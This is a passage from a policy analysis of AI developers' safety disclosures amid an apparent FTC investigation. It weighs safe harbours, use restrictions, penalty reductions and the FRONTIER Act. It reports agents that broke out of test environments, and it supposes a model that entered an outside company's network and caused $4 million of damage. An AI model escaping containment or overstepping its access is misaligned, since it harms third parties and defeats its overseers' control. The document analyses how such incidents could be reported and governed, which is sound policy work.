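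Anthropic also comes close to stating the concern about enforcement in the filing. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". That stance covers far more than its test results. Anthropic had spent much of 2026 fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, so the warning isn't evidence that lawyers were blocking system cards.

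A long list of risks also doesn't show that a company is willing to publish specific findings. The State of AI points out that a company is legally liable to investors for these statements. If Anthropic's shares fell after a disaster, shareholders could sue it for hiding the risk, and a broad warning would help it defend itself. Securities law therefore gives companies more reason to say that a model could cause harm than to publish the test that led them to think so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the filing plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company.

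Investor disclosure can still bring out more specific information. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that an amended filing in early November contained new text on AI safety. On 10 November, five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's criticism, the share offering or new internal evidence could have prompted the statement.

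No developer, lawyer or evaluator appears to have said publicly that legal review blocked or softened a safety publication after 30 September. Their silence is weak evidence that this didn't happen, because legal advice is normally confidential. For example, breach lawyers' habit of discouraging written reports became well documented only after researchers interviewed them.

### Telling the causes apart

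Anthropic's redactions for METR suggest that it withheld information for competitive reasons, and the missing cryptographic methods suggest security reasons. Each motive should lead developers to withhold different information, so what is missing offers a way to tell the motives apart.

| Possible cause | What a developer would hold back | When the change would begin |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of enforcement | Admissions of fault, missed precautions, when staff knew | Summer or autumn of 2026 |
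| Competition | Training methods, computing power, rate of progress | Years earlier, growing as rivals catch up |
| Security | Ways to attack systems, dangerous biology, victims' names | Whenever such a finding arises |
| Share offering | Claims that promote the shares or conflict with the prospectus | At Anthropic, by June 2026 |
| New reporting duties | Anything beyond the legal minimum | January 2026 in California |

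The causes can overlap. Securities law restricts how a company promotes itself during an offering, so Anthropic's lawyers had a reason to review its publications four months before the FTC's investigation became public. A new disclosure duty can also reduce voluntary disclosure if lawyers start to treat the required summary as all the company should say. Competition may also affect safety work in general. The State of AI relays an interview with Coxon, an Anthropic recruit, who called the company's safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors are moving ahead.

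Competition or security explains most of the known omissions after September better than fear of enforcement does, but these are also reasons a company can give without embarrassment. Stronger evidence of that fear would be developers leaving out material that could help their opponents in court. For example, Anthropic's July report listed precautions that could have prevented its break-ins. If developers' later incident reports still explained what the models did but no longer included such lists, competition and security would not easily explain the change.

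### What a better comparison would measure

Two months is too short a period to detect most delays, since Google and OpenAI had already taken one to two months to disclose some incidents. A developer that found something alarming in late October and kept quiet would not yet look unusually slow in early December. Staff had also started work on many of the October and November reports before the investigation was public.

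Researchers could instead read every system card from the leading developers over several years and record how many dangerous capability tests each card names, how many results it gives as numbers, which failures it reports, and how long after the model's release it appeared. They could then compare developers known to have received FTC demands with the others. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic gave 12 numerical results per card before the investigation and nine after it, while Google and Meta went from ten to nine. The drop was three for the first pair and one for the second, so the investigation might account for the difference of two.

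This method could miss an industry-wide effect, because Google's lawyers also read about the FTC's demands. Comparing topics within each company would help. The state lawsuits focus on harm to users, especially children, and contain little about biological weapons. If test results on child safety became vaguer while those on biology stayed detailed, a general increase in secrecy would not explain the difference well. Researchers would have to allow for changes in the tests, since old tests become too easy as models improve.

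Public documents cannot show what a developer removed before publication. California could find out some of it, because developers must keep unredacted copies of any required documents they redact. The state could count the redactions by reason without publishing any secrets. METR's redaction statements could serve a similar purpose if every developer accepted them on the same terms each year.

Even the full text doesn't cover tests that a developer decided not to run. Someone inside the company would have to count planned tests, completed tests and written results before lawyers decided what to publish. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting evaluators who work inside the company, even if its rivals don't. Such evaluators could keep that count, but they would need to start before the developer changed its habits. New York's and Illinois's reporting laws will take effect in early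 2027, after which it will be harder to tell whether a change in disclosure comes from enforcement or from the new duties.

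## Rules that could protect disclosure without excusing harm

A law can protect a developer's report without protecting everything the developer did. Its drafters must decide who receives the report, what the law protects and from whom, what the developer must do in return, and what conduct reporting cannot excuse. Proposals for AI differ widely on these points, and some protect auditors instead of developers.

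### Who receives the report

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine industries, including nuclear power, rail and pesticides. Few systems both help an industry learn from its failures and punish those responsible, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. A regulator can act on the reports it receives, which gives companies a reason to withhold information. It may also prefer not to hear about failures that make its own supervision look poor. An agency without enforcement powers is less likely to have either problem.

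But a neutral recipient doesn't guarantee that companies will report. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for US railways, modelled on its aviation one, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim think AI developers could be just as hard to recruit, since they compete over much of the information that useful reports would contain.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose sharing different parts of what developers report with different recipients. Governments would get all of it, including how a developer trains its models. Other developers and independent experts would get only test results, incidents and safeguards, and a developer would have to contribute reports to receive them. A dangerous capability finding would reach people who can prepare for it, without giving rivals the training methods.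 But Kolt and colleagues include the FTC among the agencies that might take part, so a developer would want to know which agencies could see its reports. They suggest that a developer could tell only some agencies about its most dangerous capabilities.

Developers have also agreed to share information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), in which governments would only observe. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose. An industry body could hardly create one, because it cannot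 bind a regulator or a court.

### What the law protects, and from whom

A use restriction protects only the report, and a privilege like the one hospitals have protects the engineers' analysis but not the logs. A penalty reduction offers the most protection because it applies to the conduct itself.

A federal agency can promise not to use a report itself, but binding state attorneys general and private plaintiffs normally takes a statute. The wording of the protection also determines whether an inspector can use a report as a lead. A bill on sightings of unidentified objects, reproduced on Congress.wiki, would prevent this by barring the agency that collects the reports from using them "or information derived therefrom" in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. The cybersecurity law CIRCIA leaves the point unclear.

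A rule could protect developers only if they report promptly, repair the fault, preserve their logs and tell anyone they harmed. It should not protect deliberate violations or false reports, or take away victims' right to compensation. Officials must also remain free to act on a continuing danger, so limits on how they use disclosed information should not prevent them from, for example, warning a software maker about a flaw.

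### What the proposals protect

GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends a safe harbour for reporting, and Kolt and colleagues suggest one too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for outside scrutiny. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would offer protection from lawsuits in exchange for oversight. The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also grant immunity, but not to developers.

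| Proposal | Who gets protection | From what | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Developers that report | To be settled in a pilot | Candid, early reporting |
| Kolt and colleagues | Developers in a reporting scheme | Liability that arises from taking part | Taking part, with sanctions for misreporting |
| Brundage and colleagues | Auditors and safety researchers | Legal risk from good-faith work | Following best practice |
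| Ball | Certified developers | Lawsuits over customers' misuse of a model | Certification by a private body that the government oversees |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers | Nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm | A licence at the time of the assessment |

Kolt and colleagues describe protection from liability "arising from participation", which could mean only that a developer can't be sued for the act of reporting, or could also cover the violation it reported. They point to environmental and financial safe harbours as models, which suggests the broader reading, but the statute would need to include it explicitly.

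Brundage and colleagues want their safe harbour to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody is responsible for a harm. The safe harbour could help an auditor who has to get around a model's safeguards to test them, but it wouldn't necessarily keep the auditor's notes from the FTC, which reportedly planned to seek information from METR.

Ball's proposal would give developers little protection over the incidents of 2026, because no customer misused the agents that broke out of tests. It could protect them more over capability findings. If a customer uses a model to hack somebody, a record showing that the model is good at hacking makes the resulting lawsuit more expensive for the developer, and a certified developer would have less to fear from that lawsuit. But the protection comes from certification, not disclosure, so a developer could keep the finding private and still be protected unless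 the certifying body required it to report.

GovAI combines its safe harbour with six other recommendations, including compulsory reporting of near misses and independent investigation of serious incidents. Starting with a pilot makes sense because nobody knows how AI developers would respond. Wei and Heim advise lawmakers to settle in advance what liability a report creates and whether a court can order its release, but they don't recommend a particular protection. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of litigation.

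### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill went to two House committees that day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one cosponsor wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI models. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

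Under the FRONTIER Act, incident reports would be confidential, but officials could use them in enforcement. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the same reports. They and the US Attorney General could sue developers that broke the bill's reporting rules or failed to follow their own safety frameworks. The bill doesn't restrict how officials can use the reports, so if a developer admitted in one that it had skipped a safety check, the report could become evidence in such a lawsuit.

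Victims could still sue under ordinary law, and the bill would not stop them from asking a court for the report. The bill exempts verifiers' assessments from freedom of information requests but not incident reports, so to withhold those, the Commerce Department would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information.

The verifiers would be licensed private organisations that continually assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Victims could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The verifier's reports would have to list every deficiency it identified and the repairs it recommended, which breach lawyers tell investigators to leave out. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy. It could remove trade secrets and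 security details, but legal risk isn't a permitted reason for redaction.

The bill defines incidents more broadly than California's law. Losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified. Developers would also have to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model, and send the government an unredacted copy of anything they redacted. But these requirements cover only assessments under the developer's own framework, so an alarming result from some other test could stay private. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill aims to displace.

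A developer with an alarming result might worry more about a suspension than a fine. Another part of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, a final one would need renewal every 90 days, and the developer could demand a hearing. These orders would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on that ground. Such orders would be more predictable than an informal request to pause research, like the one the government reportedly made over cryptography.

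### One case under three rules

Suppose a developer finds in testing that its model can break into a file-transfer program used by thousands of companies. It checks its logs and learns that the model has already entered one outside company's network and done $4 million of damage. The developer had skipped a check of its test environment that it had promised in its safety framework. The normal penalty for skipping the check is $50 million, including $6 million to recover what the developer gained by starting the test early.

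If the developer keeps quiet, there is a one-in-five chance that the regulator and the injured company will find out, so silence costs the developer $10.8 million on average. If it reports, it will certainly have to compensate the company.

The use restriction in this example binds federal and state officials and keeps the report out of court. The penalty reduction waives all but the $6 million if the developer reports promptly, fixes its test environment and compensates the company. Under every rule, the regulator can warn the maker of the program and tell the injured company what happened.

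| | No protection | Use restriction | Conditional penalty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can use the report to seek $50 million | Needs other evidence to seek $50 million | Can use the report but seek only $6 million |
| State attorney general | Can use the report if the regulator shares it | Needs other evidence | Can use the report, and can seek separate penalties unless the law covers states |
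| Injured company | Can claim $4 million and demand the report and the logs | Can claim $4 million and demand the logs | Can claim $4 million and demand the report and the logs |
| Average cost of reporting, without state penalties | $54 million | $14 million | $10 million |

With no protection, the developer keeps quiet. Nobody warns the program's maker, and the injured company will probably never learn who broke in.

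Under the use restriction, reporting still costs $3.2 million more than silence. That figure assumes the regulator's chance of finding other evidence stays at one in five, but the injured company may complain once it knows about the break-in. Its complaint wouldn't prove that the developer skipped a check, but it would give the regulator an independent reason to ask for the logs. If this raised the chance to two in five, reporting would cost $24 million.

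The penalty reduction leaves a company slightly better off reporting than staying silent. A complaint from the company doesn't change that, because the reduction applies no matter what else the regulator learns. The reduction is the better rule for the break-in, provided states don't add their own penalties.

Reducing penalties for voluntary disclosure doesn't protect a developer that publishes a capability finding, because the finding broke no rule and carries no penalty. The developer worries that a criminal will later use the model and that the victim will cite the report to prove the developer knew of the danger. A rule against using the report as evidence would keep it out of that lawsuit, but the victim could still obtain the test results and argue that the developer should not have released the model.

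A sensible law could therefore both reduce the penalty for the skipped check and restrict the use of the report on the model's capability, without affecting the injured company's claim.

### Objections to protecting developers

Critics can object that a developer would gain immunity just by confessing. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot who had once reported his own mistake to NASA praised the aviation system as a model for AI. A reader replied that lawmakers and voters would be reluctant to offer AI companies the same deal after weeks of containment failures. He or she added that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without a report, while an AI oversight body would depend on companies to volunteer the evidence.

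A partial discount answers much of this objection. In the example, the developer gives up its gain and pays for the damage, so it can't profit by breaking the rule and confessing. But the regulator may underestimate the gain. If starting early was worth $30 million and the regulator valued it at $6 million, the developer would still be $20 million better off after compensating the company. Refusing the discount for deliberate violations would help only where the regulator could prove intent. Refusing it for every repeat violation could soon leave all large developers without protection, because a developer that runs 100,000 tests a year may well make a similar mistake twice.

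Protection could also attract trivial reports, as the EPA's discounts did, and reports of near misses would add to the volume. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and about four in five caused none. A regulator could ask for full reports on serious events and periodic totals for the rest. It could also protect only what each report discloses, so that reporting ten minor errors would not shield a developer from the penalty for a serious one it left out. This removes the reward for reporting trivia, but to get serious events reported, the regulator also needs a better chance of finding them itself.

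Victims may lose the evidence they need most, as injured patients can when a hospital's analysis is privileged. Keeping the logs available only partly solves this, because a small company may be unable to interpret millions of lines. GovAI also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve and more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer. These would help, because a victim has to trace a break-in before it can sue. An independent investigation could also give the victim a readable account, provided the law let the victim use the factual findings in court. The objection is right about any law that protects the analysis and offers victims nothing in its place.

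A broad restriction on using disclosed information could undermine a case a regulator already had. In 1990 a US appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair because witnesses might have drawn on testimony he had given Congress under immunity. If a rule barred regulators from using "information derived" from a report, a developer under investigation could report everything it knew and then challenge each piece of evidence against it on similar grounds.

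The law could deny protection for anything already under investigation, though this might exclude much of what OpenAI and Anthropic could report while the FTC's inquiry continues. Sending reports to a separate agency would also help, because investigators who had never seen a report could more easily show that they found the evidence themselves. Reducing penalties for developers that disclose would remove the need to prove where evidence came from, since the regulator could use everything in the report and would give up only part of the fine.

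### Compulsory reporting with heavier penalties for concealment

Lawmakers could instead require developers to test and report, and punish concealment heavily. The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation's *AI Incident Reporting* (2026) calls voluntary disclosure structurally inadequate and proposes compulsory reports with confidentiality protections. Some evidence suggests that compulsion improves behaviour as well as reporting. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Aniket Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by about 10%.

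In the invented case, if the law required reporting but did not protect the report, the extra penalty for concealment would have to exceed $216 million before reporting became cheaper than silence. With the use restriction, it would only have to exceed $16 million. Better detection also reduces the penalty required. If inspections gave the regulator a 50% chance of discovering the break-in, an extra penalty of just over $54 million would be enough, even without protection.

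The FRONTIER Act could produce penalties of that size, because it allows up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. A developer that hid an incident for 217 days could owe $217 million if a court imposed the maximum.

Heavy penalties for concealment give developers a reason not to look for problems, because a developer can only conceal a problem it knows about. A duty to test would counter this only if it were specific. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers exploited unclear rules on which defect documents they had to hand over. The carmakers denied that the defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled its vehicles for the same problems. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could check what the largest AI developers had tested, since the verifiers would have access to the developers' staff and unredacted records.

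### Why a protected report may stay unpublished

A use restriction can discourage publication. Plaintiffs can't use an account that a developer sends to a protected channel, but if the developer also posts the account on its website, they can use the posted version. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to recommend making only the confidential report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would release information about incidents only in anonymised, aggregated form, starting by January 2028. There are so few large developers that officials might have to remove most of the detail to keep them anonymous.

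Lawmakers could extend the protection to a public account of the same event. US evidence law already gives repairs similar protection. An injured person generally can't use a later repair to prove negligence, so a shop can fix a broken step without appearing to admit fault. But courts often allow the investigation that led to the repair as evidence, so a developer's published list of missed precautions would need separate protection.

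Under CircleID's proposed pilot, reports would stay confidential but their lessons would be made public, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. A developer could correct errors and point out specific risks, but would not decide alone what was safe to publish. This could work well for incidents, because other developers can learn to check every route out of a test environment without knowing whose model escaped.

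The lesson is harder to separate from a capability finding, because others need to know what the model can do. Publishing that may help attackers or prompt rivals to speed up, and legal protection for the developer prevents neither. A regulator could tell the makers of vulnerable software first and the public after they had fixed it. But even a developer with complete immunity might prefer never to publish, so a government that wants the public to know has to require the developer to publish the finding or do so itself.
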